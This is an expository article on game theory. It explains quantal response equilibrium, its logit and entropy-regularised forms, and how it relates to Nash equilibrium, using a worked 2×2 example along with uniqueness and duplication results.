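# Quantal response equilibrium and its relation to Nash equilibrium in normal-form games

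## What is a Nash equilibrium, and why might one want a smoother version of it?

Quantal response equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995 as a model of players who favour better actions over worse ones but do not always pick the best. It generalises Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome, in which every player does as well as possible given what the others do. The two concepts differ mainly in the rule that turns a player's expected payoffs into a choice.

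### Games, mixed strategies and payoff vectors

A normal-form game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. We write u_i(a) for player i's payoff when the players choose the combination a. Each player chooses without seeing the others' choices.

The example from here on is a small game in which Row chooses T or B (top or bottom) and Column chooses L or R (left or right). Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

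| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wins on the diagonal, at (T,L) or (B,R), and Column wins at the other two outcomes. If the 9 were a 1, this would be Matching Pennies, the game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The 9 makes one of Row's two ways of winning much more valuable than the other.

The payoffs do more than rank the outcomes. Osborne's textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004) interprets payoffs as numbers whose expected value represents a player's preferences over lotteries. Row's 9 therefore means that Row is indifferent between getting (B,R) for certain and a lottery that yields (T,L) with probability 1/9 and an outcome with payoff 0 otherwise. The payoffs need not be sums of money, and they can represent the preferences of a player who strongly dislikes risk.

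A mixed strategy x_i is a probability distribution over player i's actions, and x_i(a) is the probability that player i plays action a. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on a single action. A profile x = (x_1, ..., x_n) contains one mixed strategy for each player, and x_−i is the profile without player i's strategy. The players randomise independently. In the example, a profile is determined by p, the probability that Row plays T, and q, the probability that Column plays L.

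The payoff vector v_i lists what each of player i's actions earns on average against the others' mixed strategies: v_i(a) = u_i(a, x_−i). In the example

v_Row = (9q, 1 − q) for T and B,

v_Column = (1 − p, p) for L and R.

Row's vector depends only on what Column does, and Column's only on what Row does. A player's expected payoff from a whole mixed strategy is then a weighted average of the entries in that player's own vector:

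u_i(x) = Σ_a x_i(a) v_i(a).

The player's expected payoff is linear in x_i. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, call the vector v_i the player's utility gradient, because v_i(a) is the rate at which the payoff grows as probability moves onto action a. Most of the awkward features of mixed equilibria come from this linearity.

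### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response to x_−i is any mixed strategy z that maximizes u_i(z, x_−i). A mixed strategy's payoff is an average of pure-strategy payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them, so some pure strategy is always a best response. Osborne shows that for a player with two actions, either the first action is the unique best response, the second is, or both earn the same and every mixture of them is a best response. A strategy that mixes two or more actions is therefore never the *unique* best response.

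In their lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) prove the general result that a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every action it plays with positive probability is a best response. If one of those actions were not a best response, the player could earn more by moving its probability to a better action. Conversely, if all of them are best responses, they all earn the same maximum payoff, and so does the mixture. A player who mixes in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between the actions in the mix.

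A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone:

u_i(z, x_−i) ≤ u_i(x) for every player i and every mixed strategy z.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite normal-form game has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The proof maps each strategy profile to the set of profiles made up of best responses to it. Each set is convex, meaning that any blend of two of its members also belongs to it, and the mapping has a closed graph, meaning that the graph contains all its limit points. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some profile belongs to its own set, and this profile is an equilibrium. The proof does not give a procedure for finding it, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and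 colleagues (2023) stress in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*.

Nash's theorem does not guarantee that a game has only one equilibrium. Osborne gives the example of two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different concerts. Each person gets 2 from meeting at their own favourite, 1 from meeting at the other's, and 0 if they go to different concerts. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, both people are certain to go to the same concert. In the third, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3 and earns 2/3 on average, which is less than the 1 they would get from meeting at the other person's favourite.

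### The equilibrium of the example

The running example has exactly one equilibrium, and a short argument finds it. Suppose Row played T for certain. Column's best response would be R, and against R Row would do better with B. Suppose instead that Row played B for certain. Column would answer with L, and against L Row would do better with T. So Row must mix in any equilibrium, and a player who mixes is indifferent:

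9q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/10.

Column is therefore mixing too, and must also be indifferent:

1 − p = p, which gives p = 1/2.

At p = 1/2, q = 1/10, Row expects 0.9 from either action and Column expects 0.5 from either action.

In equilibrium, Row's payoffs determine Column's probabilities, and Column's payoffs determine Row's. If we replace the 9 with 99, Column plays L only one time in a hundred, while Row still plays T exactly half the time. Most people meeting the game for the first time would expect Row to play T more often when the prize for a successful T is eleven times as large.

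Osborne and Rubinstein give a version with a lesson for law enforcement. A soldier on night guard may sleep or stay awake, and an officer may inspect or not. With their first set of payoffs, in equilibrium the soldier sleeps half the time and the officer inspects half the time. If a harsher punishment lowers the soldier's payoff from being caught asleep from 1 to −10, the soldier sleeps exactly as often as before, but the officer's inspection rate falls from 1/2 to 1/13. To make the soldier sleep less, one has to change the *officer's* payoffs. If the officer's payoff from catching a sleeping soldier rises from 1 to 9, the soldier sleeps only 10% of the time.

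Real players do not seem so indifferent to their own payoffs. The same notes report experimental results for a game in which player 1 wins 2 from player 2 if both choose A, wins 1 if both choose B, and wins nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses A one time in three. In the experiment, 65% of the 2,049 people in the role of player 1 chose A, the action with the larger prize, and 82% of the 1,780 people in the role of player 2 chose B, compared with two thirds in equilibrium.

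### How far a profile is from equilibrium

Few profiles that anyone observes or computes will satisfy the equilibrium condition exactly, so it helps to have a measure of how badly a profile fails it. The Nash gap, also known as exploitability, is the most that any single player could gain by deviating alone:

Nash gap of x = max_i [ max_a v_i(a) − u_i(x) ].

The Nash gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a profile whose Nash gap is at most ε. Some researchers add up the players' possible gains instead of taking the largest. Gemp and colleagues list this sum as NashConv.

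In the example, suppose both players toss a fair coin, so p = q = 1/2. Row's payoff vector is (4.5, 0.5) and its expected payoff is 2.5, so Row would gain 2 by switching to T for certain. Column is indifferent between its actions, so the Nash gap is 2.

The gap measures forgone payoff, so strategies can have a small gap and still be far from equilibrium. At p = 1/2 and q = 0.12, which is close to equilibrium, Row's actions earn 1.08 and 0.88, an even mix of them earns 0.98, and the gap is 0.1. At p = 1 and q = 1/10, Row always plays T but is indifferent between its actions. Column earns 0.9 and could earn 1 by always playing R, so the gap is again 0.1. An error of 0.02 in Column's probability therefore produces the same gap as an error of 0.5 in Row's.

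The size of ε also depends on the units of payoff. Gemp and colleagues scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the payoffs in the running example by 9 to match would shrink a gap of 0.1 to about 0.011 without changing anyone's behaviour.

### The jump in the best response

If Column's probability q is 0.099, T earns Row 0.891 and B earns 0.901, so Row's best response is to play B every time. If q is 0.101, T earns 0.909 and B earns 0.899, so the best response is to play T every time. This shift of 0.002 in Column's behaviour, which nobody could detect without watching a great many rounds, reverses Row's best response. Tiny changes in the payoffs can also change the best response abruptly. If q is exactly 1/10 and Row's prize rises from 9 to 9.01, T earns 0.901 against 0.9 for B, and Row's best response changes from any mixture of the two to T every time.

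Row's best response, plotted against q, is a step that stays at p = 0 until q = 1/10, where it jumps to p = 1. Column's best response is also a step, with its jump at p = 1/2, and the equilibrium is where the two jumps cross, at p = 1/2 and q = 1/10. Nash's proof works because every mixture is a best response when a player is indifferent, which fills in the jump. The mathematics is sound, but as a description of how people behave it is strange in two ways.

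A best response does not depend on how much is at stake. At q = 0.101, choosing B by mistake lowers Row's expected payoff by 0.01. At q = 1/2, it lowers it by 4. The best response gives B a probability of zero in both cases, though one would expect a person, a firm, or a population of either to make the first mistake often and the second rarely.

The other problem is that Row has no motive to play the equilibrium mixture. At the equilibrium Row must play T with probability 1/2, but Row earns 0.9 from any probability of playing T. The probability has to be 1/2 because any other would give Column a reason to abandon the one-in-ten mixture, and in a single play of the game Row has no interest in keeping Column indifferent. Osborne and Rubinstein object on these grounds to reading a mixed strategy as a deliberate choice. They argue that people who randomise on purpose usually do so to influence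 somebody. A tax authority, for example, wants taxpayers to know that it audits at random, and it cares about the audit rate.

One reply, from Osborne, treats the equilibrium as a steady state. Row may stand for a large population in which half always play T and half always play B, so nobody needs to toss a coin. But every member of that population still earns 0.9 either way, so if the share of T players drifted up to 60%, no Row player would have a reason to switch back. The correction would have to come through Column, who would then earn 0.6 from R and 0.4 from L and so would do best by always playing R. On a second reading, a mixed strategy describes what the other players believe about someone who in fact picks a single action. Osborne and Rubinstein complain that the equilibrium then has little predictive content. In the running example it has none, because both actions of both players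 are best responses and any outcome is consistent with the beliefs. A third reading lets each player's action depend on minor private factors such as mood. Osborne and Rubinstein find this fragile, since a change in a manager's breakfast could then shift prices, and they note that economists who rely on this reading rarely specify the factors.

All three readings are attempts to explain the right probabilities while keeping the step. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) introduces newcomers to quantal response theory, which replaces the step with a smooth S-shaped curve, most often the softmax function. On this curve, the probability of an action rises continuously with its payoff advantage. Each mixture on the curve is the only response to a particular difference in payoffs, and mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely.

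## What is a quantal response equilibrium?

The softmax response turns a payoff vector into a mixed strategy without any jump. Given the vector v_i and a temperature τ > 0, player i plays action a with probability

x_i(a) = exp(v_i(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(v_i(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions. Economists usually write the rule with the precision λ = 1/τ, so that exp(λ v_i(a)) takes the place of exp(v_i(a)/τ), and call it the logit response. Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the sum:

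x_i(a) / x_i(b) = exp((v_i(a) − v_i(b)) / τ).

The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their payoffs, and each increase of τ in that difference multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by e, about 2.72. Larger mistakes are therefore less likely. At τ = 1, Row chooses B almost half the time when Column plays L with probability 0.101, because B is then only slightly worse than T. When Column plays L half the time, B is much worse, and Row chooses it 1.8% of the time.

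Raising the temperature moves the response towards uniform play, and lowering it moves the response towards the best response. At every temperature above zero, each action has a positive probability, even one that does worse than another action whatever the opponents do.

### Correct beliefs and noisy choices

The payoff vector depends on what the other players do, and they are responding too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, closed this loop by defining a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a fixed point of the process. In the logit form, a QRE at temperature τ is a profile x in which every player's strategy is the softmax response to the others' strategies:

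x_i(a) = exp(v_i(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(v_i(b)/τ) for every player i and action a, with each v_i computed from x itself.

Each player's beliefs about the others are therefore correct. Row responds to the actual probabilities of Column's actions, including Column's mistakes. Players err only in that they do not always choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

A QRE always exists. Let B map each profile x to the profile of softmax responses to x. A QRE is then a profile with B(x) = x. Expected payoffs vary continuously with x, so B is continuous. The set of profiles is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, and B maps it into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees a profile with B(x) = x. Nash's 1950 proof used Kakutani's more general theorem because a player can have many best responses to a profile, whereas the softmax response is always unique.

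In the running example at τ = 1, the two conditions are

p = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 10q)),

q = 1 / (1 + exp(2p − 1)).

The equations have no closed-form solution, but they can be solved numerically with a pocket calculator by starting with q = 0.5, computing Row's response p, computing Column's response to that p, and repeating.

| Round | p (Row plays T) | q (Column plays L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.276 |
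| 2 | 0.853 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 0.887 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.312 |
| 6 | 0.892 | 0.313 |
| 7 | 0.894 | 0.313 |

The values alternately overshoot and undershoot by smaller amounts, settling at about p = 0.894, q = 0.313. Substituting these values back into the payoffs confirms the fixed point. At q = 0.313, Row's payoff vector is (2.817, 0.687), a difference of 2.13, so the odds on T are exp(2.13) = 8.41 to 1, a probability of 0.894. At p = 0.894, Column's payoff vector is (0.106, 0.894), so the odds on L are exp(−0.788) = 0.455 to 1, a probability of 0.313.

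The Nash equilibrium of this game is p = 1/2, q = 1/10. In the quantal response equilibrium, Row plays T far more than half the time, as most newcomers to the game would expect. Column still plays R more often than L, but R's expected payoff is less than one unit higher, so at this temperature Column chooses L nearly a third of the time.

### Where the exponential comes from

The logit rule has its origins in psychology. Experimenters found that when people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder, their answers became more random as the difference shrank. Louis Thurstone modelled such choices in 1927, and R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that people choose each option in proportion to its strength. If payoffs measure strength, an action worth 2 against an alternative worth 1 has probability 2/3. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues note that this ratio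 rule fails with negative payoffs and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the probabilities. Putting the payoffs in exponentials solves both problems and gives the logit rule. Daniel McFadden applied it to decisions such as a commuter's choice of route, and McKelvey and Palfrey extended it to games, where the payoffs themselves depend on other people's choices.

The logit rule also follows exactly from a story about errors. Suppose a player perceives each action's payoff as v(a) + τε_a, where the ε_a are random shocks, and then picks the action that looks best. Let the shocks be independent draws from the Gumbel (or extreme-value) distribution, for which the probability that ε is at most z is exp(−e^(−z)). Write w_a = exp(v(a)/τ) and define

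s_a = exp(−(v(a) + τε_a)/τ) = e^(−ε_a) / w_a.

The action that looks best is the one with the smallest s_a. The probability that e^(−ε_a) exceeds t is the probability that ε_a is below −log t, which is e^(−t). So s_a behaves like the waiting time of an alarm clock that rings at random at rate w_a, and the probability that it has not rung by time t is exp(−w_a t). Action a wins if its clock rings first, which happens with probability

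∫ w_a exp(−w_a t) · Π_{b≠a} exp(−w_b t) dt = w_a / Σ_b w_b,

with t running from zero to infinity. This is the softmax formula. The standard deviation of each shock to perceived payoff is about 1.28τ, so at τ = 1 the players in the example misjudge each payoff by a little more than one unit, in a game whose payoffs run from 0 to 9.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, list several ways to understand the shocks. They may be errors in working out expected payoffs, or real influences on a player's preferences that the game leaves out, or just a device for smoothing the best response. If they are real influences that each player observes privately, nobody makes mistakes at all. Every player best-responds exactly to payoffs that an outsider cannot fully see. This resembles the third reading of mixed strategies above, in which private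 factors such as mood decide the action. John Harsanyi's 1973 version of that idea let the private factors shrink to nothing, and in a QRE they keep their size. (The softmax has another derivation without any shocks, in which players value the entropy of their own strategies.)

### How much the noise can explain

The shocks need not be Gumbel. Normally distributed shocks give the probit rule, whose curve looks much like the logit's. A structural QRE is an equilibrium built this way from any continuous distribution of shocks that have mean zero and are independent across players. Brouwer's theorem again guarantees that one exists.

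That definition turns out to be too generous. Haile and colleagues proved that for any normal-form game and any behaviour that gives every action some probability, there are shocks that make the behaviour a structural QRE. It remains true if a player's shocks must be independent across actions, and also if they must all have the same distribution but may depend on one another. A simple case shows how. Let one action be worth 1 and another 2. The better action's shock is always zero, and the worse one's is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero. The player now picks the worse action nine times out of ten. (Spreading each shock slightly around these values makes the distribution continuous.)

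To recover some content, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, put conditions on the response itself. They call a quantal response function regular if it satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has positive probability.
- Continuity: probabilities vary continuously and differentiably with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: raising an action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
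- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower.

A regular QRE is a fixed point of regular quantal response functions. The logit rule is one of these functions, as is any rule based on shocks drawn independently from one distribution with full support.

The axioms rule out four fifths of all possible profiles in the running example. T earns more than B when q is above 1/10, and L earns more than R when p is below 1/2. If q were below 1/10, monotonicity would put p below 1/2, which would put q above 1/2, a contradiction. So q is at least 1/10, which puts p at 1/2 or above and q at 1/2 or below. The logit rule can reach every interior point of this region if Row and Column have different temperatures, but only a curve within it if they share a single τ.

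Goeree and colleagues also proved in the 2005 paper that raising Row's prize in a game of this type strictly raises p and strictly lowers q in any regular QRE. At τ = 1, raising the prize from 9 to 99 pushes p above 0.999 and lowers q to 0.269. In the Nash equilibrium, p stays at 1/2.

Many regular rules remain, and most applied work uses the logit because it is easy to handle. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, offer a better reason to use it. They consider people who play two unrelated games at once and add up the payoffs. A solution concept permits bracketing if playing each game separately, according to one of its solutions, is also a solution of the combined game. They prove that if such a concept treats all players alike and never makes an action with a lower expected payoff more likely than a better one, its solutions are either all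 Nash equilibria or all logit QREs with one fixed λ.

The heart of the proof is short. Let r_x be the probability that a player takes a prize of x over nothing, and combine three such choices with prizes x, y and x + y. Taking the first two prizes and missing the third earns exactly as much as missing the first two and taking the third. If players sometimes miss prizes, the axioms make the two outcomes equally likely. Write o(x) for the odds of taking a prize of x, which are r_x / (1 − r_x). Equal likelihood then means that

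o(x) · o(y) = o(x + y).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log odds for a prize of x + y are the log odds for x plus those for y. The only monotone functions with this property are multiples of x, so the log odds are λx, which is the logit rule. If players never miss a prize, the same axioms lead to Nash equilibrium. Probit QRE does not permit bracketing. The axioms also require λ to be the same in every game, but Sandomirskiy and colleagues note that McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber rejected this in an experiment in 2000.

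### Constants and units

Adding 5 to all of Row's payoffs multiplies every term in the softmax by exp(5/τ). This factor cancels, so Row's choice probabilities don't change. The constant may also depend on Column's action. If Row receives a bonus of 5 whenever Column plays L, both of Row's actions earn 5q more in expectation, and Row's response stays the same. These changes to payoffs also leave Nash equilibria unchanged.

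Multiplying every payoff by a positive constant K has the same effect on responses as dividing τ by K. Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that this leaves the set of logit equilibria over all temperatures unchanged. The equilibrium at any given τ does change, so a temperature is meaningful only relative to the units of payoff. For example, suppose we divide the running example's payoffs by 9 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The equilibrium at p = 0.894, q = 0.313 now occurs at τ = 1/9 instead of τ = 1. At τ = 1, the rescaled game has the equilibrium p = 0.608, q = 0.494, which the original game has at τ = 9. Multiplying only Row's payoffs by K is equivalent to dividing only Row's temperature by K. None of these changes affects the Nash equilibria.

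People's errors may not work this way. Goeree and colleagues note in the 2005 paper that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. For such cases they suggest a power rule, which makes probabilities proportional to v(a)^(1/τ). Multiplying payoffs by a constant does not change these probabilities, but adding a constant does. The power rule is regular, and no additive shocks can produce it.

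### Copying an action

The softmax's predictions can change when the same action is listed twice. If a player's two actions, A and B, have the same expected payoff, the softmax gives each a probability of 1/2. If A is instead listed as two actions, A1 and A2, with identical consequences for everybody, the softmax gives each of the three actions 1/3, so the player does A two thirds of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's rule in 1960, and McFadden's example is the usual illustration. Travellers who don't care about colour are equally likely to take a train or a red bus. If the company paints half of its buses blue, the rule predicts that two thirds of travellers will take a bus.

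Having k copies of an action has the same effect as adding τ log k to its payoff, so at τ = 1 a single duplicate raises its effective payoff by 0.69. If we duplicate Row's action B in the running example, the fixed point at τ = 1 moves to p = 0.841, q = 0.336. Row plays each copy of B with probability 0.080, and the total probability of B rises from 0.106 to 0.159. Column plays L slightly more often because Row plays T less often. In the Nash equilibrium, Row still plays T half the time and divides the other half between the copies in any proportion, and Column still plays L one time in ten.

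The shift occurs because each copy gets its own Gumbel shock, and two draws are more likely than one to produce a large value. A person who misjudges the red bus should misjudge the blue bus in the same way, so the copies ought to share a shock. Partly for this reason, the generalised equilibrium in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) drops the assumption of independent and identical shocks. But the modeller must then decide which shocks are correlated, and Haile and colleagues' theorem shows how much a model can explain when the shocks are chosen freely.

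In some games, adding a copy of a strategy can change the whole prediction. Hilbe (2010), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, takes a game in which both players earn 180 if they both play High and 90 if they both play Low. Column also has a safe option that always pays 40 and is not used in any Nash equilibrium. Row earns 160 from Low if Column takes the safe option. The path of logit equilibria that starts at uniform play ends at High as the temperature falls to zero. If the safe option is listed twice under different names, the path ends at Low. Under uniform play, Column then takes the safe option with probability one half instead of one third, which makes Low much more attractive to Row.

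Hilbe proved that every smooth theory has the problem. Suppose a formula rates Row's actions, varies differentiably with the payoffs, and ignores copies of Column's actions. Now suppose we list one of Column's actions three times and raise Row's payoff by a small amount against either one or two of the copies. Both changes give the same game once we delete repeats, so the formula must give the same ratings. Raising the payoff against the second copy therefore has no marginal effect, and the same argument applies to all of Row's other payoffs. The formula cannot depend on Row's payoffs at all, so it cannot rate even a strictly dominated action (one that earns less than another whatever Column does) below the best. Nash equilibrium avoids the problem because it can change discontinuously as payoffs change.

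People sometimes respond to duplicated strategies, but not in the pattern the softmax rule predicts. In *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Strategies*, Arad, Bachi and Maltz (2023) had 238 students in Tel Aviv play four coordination games and four games with a single equilibrium, with and without a duplicate of one of the row player's strategies. In the coordination games, row players chose the duplicated strategy more often, and column players chose the best response to it more often. The researchers found no effect on either player in the games with a single equilibrium, whereas under the softmax rule a duplicate adds weight in both kinds of game. They think the duplicate helps players coordinate by drawing attention to one equilibrium.

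### One equilibrium or several

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but allows many. At a high enough temperature τ there is only one, because the response map becomes a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two profiles by at most some fixed factor below 1. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, gives a precise version for two-player games and other cases in which each payoff vector is linear in the others' strategies. The softmax response moves at most 1/(2τ) times as far as the payoff vector does, and this bound is tight when two actions each have probability 1/2. If payoff vectors move at most L times as far as the profile does, the response map multiplies distances by at most L/(2τ), which is below 1 when τ is above L/2. The map would then have to bring any two fixed points closer together, but it leaves fixed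 points in place, so there can be only one. Repeated responses converge to it from any start. Earlier arguments of this kind required τ to be above L.

At a very high temperature, the unique equilibrium is also close to uniform, because the odds of one action over another cannot exceed exp(D/τ), where D is the gap between the player's largest and smallest payoffs. At τ = 100, the running example has p = 0.510 and q = 0.500.

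Wang's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but often much stronger than necessary. In the running example, the constant L is 5 (ignoring changes that shift both of a player's payoffs equally), so the condition guarantees uniqueness above τ = 2.5. But the game has a single logit equilibrium at every temperature, because Row's probability of playing T rises with q, Column's probability of playing L falls with p, and a rising curve and a falling curve can cross only once.

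Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, also have a unique logit equilibrium at every temperature. The proof, which *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends to certain networks of players, uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only when they are equal. If x and y are both equilibria, taking logarithms of the softmax formula and combining the two gives

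τ Σ_i [KL(x_i, y_i) + KL(y_i, x_i)] = Σ_i Σ_a (x_i(a) − y_i(a)) (v_i(a; x) − v_i(a; y)),

where v_i(a; x) is the payoff of action a against profile x. The right-hand side consists entirely of sums of the two players' payoffs, which are zero in a zero-sum game. Every divergence must then be zero, and x = y.

Coordination games behave differently because a player's lean towards one action encourages the other to lean the same way. Let two players earn 1 each if they choose the same of two actions and nothing otherwise. If m is the probability of the first action minus that of the second, any logit equilibrium satisfies

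m = tanh(m / (2τ)),

which is also the equation of Wang's smallest example. Uniform play, m = 0, is always a solution. Near zero the right-hand side has slope 1/(2τ). For τ of 1/2 or more, each player leans less than the other does, the leaning dies out, and uniform play is the only equilibrium. Below 1/2, a slight lean grows as the players respond to each other, and two more equilibria appear. At τ = 0.25 the players can choose the first action with probability 0.979, 0.5 or 0.021. Bland and Turocy, citing McKelvey and Palfrey, report that at any given precision the number of logit equilibria is odd in all but exceptional games.

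When payoffs are less symmetric, one equilibrium usually exists at every temperature, and the others appear or disappear in pairs. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues describe a game in which two people choose high or low effort and the gain from high effort is p − 0.4, where p is the probability that the other person also chooses high effort. At temperature τ = 0.1 there are three equilibria, at p = 0.022, 0.329 and 0.997. The middle one is unstable, since a population slightly above or below it would drift away from it. As the temperature rises, the two lower equilibria approach each other, and at about τ = 0.145 they merge and disappear. The high-effort equilibrium survives and moves towards uniform play, reaching p = 0.533 at τ = 1.

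## Why does valuing entropy produce the softmax response?

A player who cares only about expected payoff has no reason to mix unless two actions tie. Now suppose the player also values being unpredictable. The standard measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy,

H(x_i) = −Σ_a x_i(a) log x_i(a),

where log is the natural logarithm and an action with probability zero contributes nothing. Entropy is zero for a pure strategy. It is largest for the uniform mix over m actions, where it equals log m, so with two actions it cannot exceed 0.693. If one unit of entropy is worth τ units of payoff, the player chooses the mixed strategy x_i that maximises

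Σ_a x_i(a) v_i(a) + τ H(x_i),

taking the payoff vector v_i as given. The solution is the softmax response at temperature τ.

### Solving the player's problem

We drop the index i. The probabilities must sum to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier μ, which acts as a price on probability, builds this constraint into the objective:

Σ_a x(a) v(a) − τ Σ_a x(a) log x(a) − μ (Σ_a x(a) − 1).

The derivative of x log x is log x + 1. Setting the derivative with respect to x(a) to zero therefore gives

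v(a) − τ log x(a) − τ − μ = 0.

Since τ and μ are the same for every action, the quantity v(a) − τ log x(a) must also be the same for every action. Call it c. Then x(a) = exp(v(a)/τ) · exp(−c/τ), and because the probabilities sum to 1, exp(c/τ) equals Σ_b exp(v(b)/τ). Substituting this back gives

x(a) = exp(v(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(v(b)/τ).

The constant c is also the value of the maximum. If we average the equation v(a) − τ log x(a) = c over the actions, weighting each by x(a), the left-hand side becomes the expected payoff plus τ times the entropy. So

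maximum = τ log Σ_a exp(v(a)/τ).

The second derivative of −x log x is −1/x, which is negative for all x > 0, so the objective is strictly concave and this point is its only maximum. Any other strategy gives an objective value lower by exactly τ times the strategy's KL divergence from the softmax. We will use this identity when we discuss the QRE gap.

Row's choice in the running example shows the trade-off. At τ = 1 and q = 0.313, T earns 2.817 and B earns 0.687.

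| Probability of T | Expected payoff | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.752 | 0.693 | 2.445 |
| 0.8 | 2.391 | 0.500 | 2.891 |
| 0.894 | 2.591 | 0.338 | 2.929 |
| 0.95 | 2.710 | 0.199 | 2.909 |
| 1 | 2.817 | 0 | 2.817 |

The sum peaks at 2.929 when Row plays T with probability 0.894, the softmax probability. The formula gives the same maximum, log(exp(2.817) + exp(0.687)) = 2.929. Compared with playing T every time, Row gives up 0.226 of payoff and gains 0.338 of entropy. At the peak, shifting a little more probability from B to T would raise the expected payoff at a rate of 2.13, the difference between the two payoffs, and lower the entropy at the same rate, log(0.894/0.106).

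### The regularised game

Now let every player have this objective. In the regularised game, player i's payoff from a profile x is

u_i(x) + τ H(x_i).

The softmax response is the only strategy that maximises player i's regularised payoff against the others' strategies. A profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game exactly when each x_i is the softmax response to the others' strategies, which means the profile is a logit QRE.

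The Nash equilibrium of the original game usually fails this test. At p = 1/2 and q = 1/10, Row has no reason to change, since its two actions tie and an even mix has the most entropy. Column's actions also tie, but it plays L only one time in ten, which gives an entropy of 0.325. Moving to an even mix would raise Column's entropy by 0.368 at no loss of payoff. Column therefore has a reason to abandon its Nash mixture, which served only to keep Row indifferent.

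The regularised game is not a normal-form game, because the entropy bonus depends on a player's probabilities rather than the action taken, so no table of outcomes can represent it. In the original game, Row's payoff plotted against p is a straight line, so it is highest at one end unless the line is flat. Entropy bends the line into a dome with a single peak, and three properties of the softmax response follow from this shape.

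First, the best response is always unique. If the share of Row players choosing T drifted away from 0.894, Row players would have a reason to return to it. They have no such reason in the original game's Nash equilibrium.

The peak is also never at the edge, because entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero. If Row plays T for certain when T earns 2.817 and B earns 0.687, moving one thousandth of the probability to B lowers the expected payoff by 0.002 but raises entropy by 0.008. Even if B were worse by 20 instead of 2.13, B's probability at the peak would still be about two in a billion.

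Finally, the peak moves smoothly. When Column's q goes from 0.099 to 0.101, Row's ordinary best response jumps from p = 0 to p = 1, but at τ = 1 the regularised best response only goes from 0.4975 to 0.5025. This helps anyone who has to estimate payoffs before solving a game. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that an arbitrarily small error in the estimates can make a Nash equilibrium jump. They prove that an equilibrium combining quantal response with risk aversion moves at most in proportion to the error. Entropy alone does not guarantee this for every game. In the effort game above, two of the three logit equilibria merge and vanish near τ = 0.145, so a tiny change in payoffs would force players near one of them to jump to the third.

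### One equilibrium in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the regularised equilibrium solves a single optimisation problem. Let u(x, y) be Row's expected payoff when Row plays x and Column plays y, so that Column's is −u(x, y). Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, write the regularised game as

max over x, min over y of f(x, y) = u(x, y) + τ H(x) − τ H(y).

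Column's entropy has a minus sign because Column values entropy and is minimising. This term does not affect Row's incentives because Row does not control y.

The KL argument in the previous section already proved that zero-sum games have a unique logit equilibrium at every positive temperature. The max-min form shows what entropy contributes to the result. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) were two different solutions. If x = x′, then y and y′ would both be the unique best response to the same strategy, so they would be equal too. So x and x′ must differ. Since x is the unique best response to y,

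f(x, y) > f(x′, y) ≥ f(x′, y′),

where the second step holds because y′ minimises f against x′. But x′ is a best response to y′ and y is a best response to x, so

f(x′, y′) ≥ f(x, y′) ≥ f(x, y).

The two lines contradict each other. Without entropy, the objective is linear in each player's strategy, so a best response need not be unique and the strict inequality weakens to "at least as large". The contradiction then disappears, and the game can have many equilibria.

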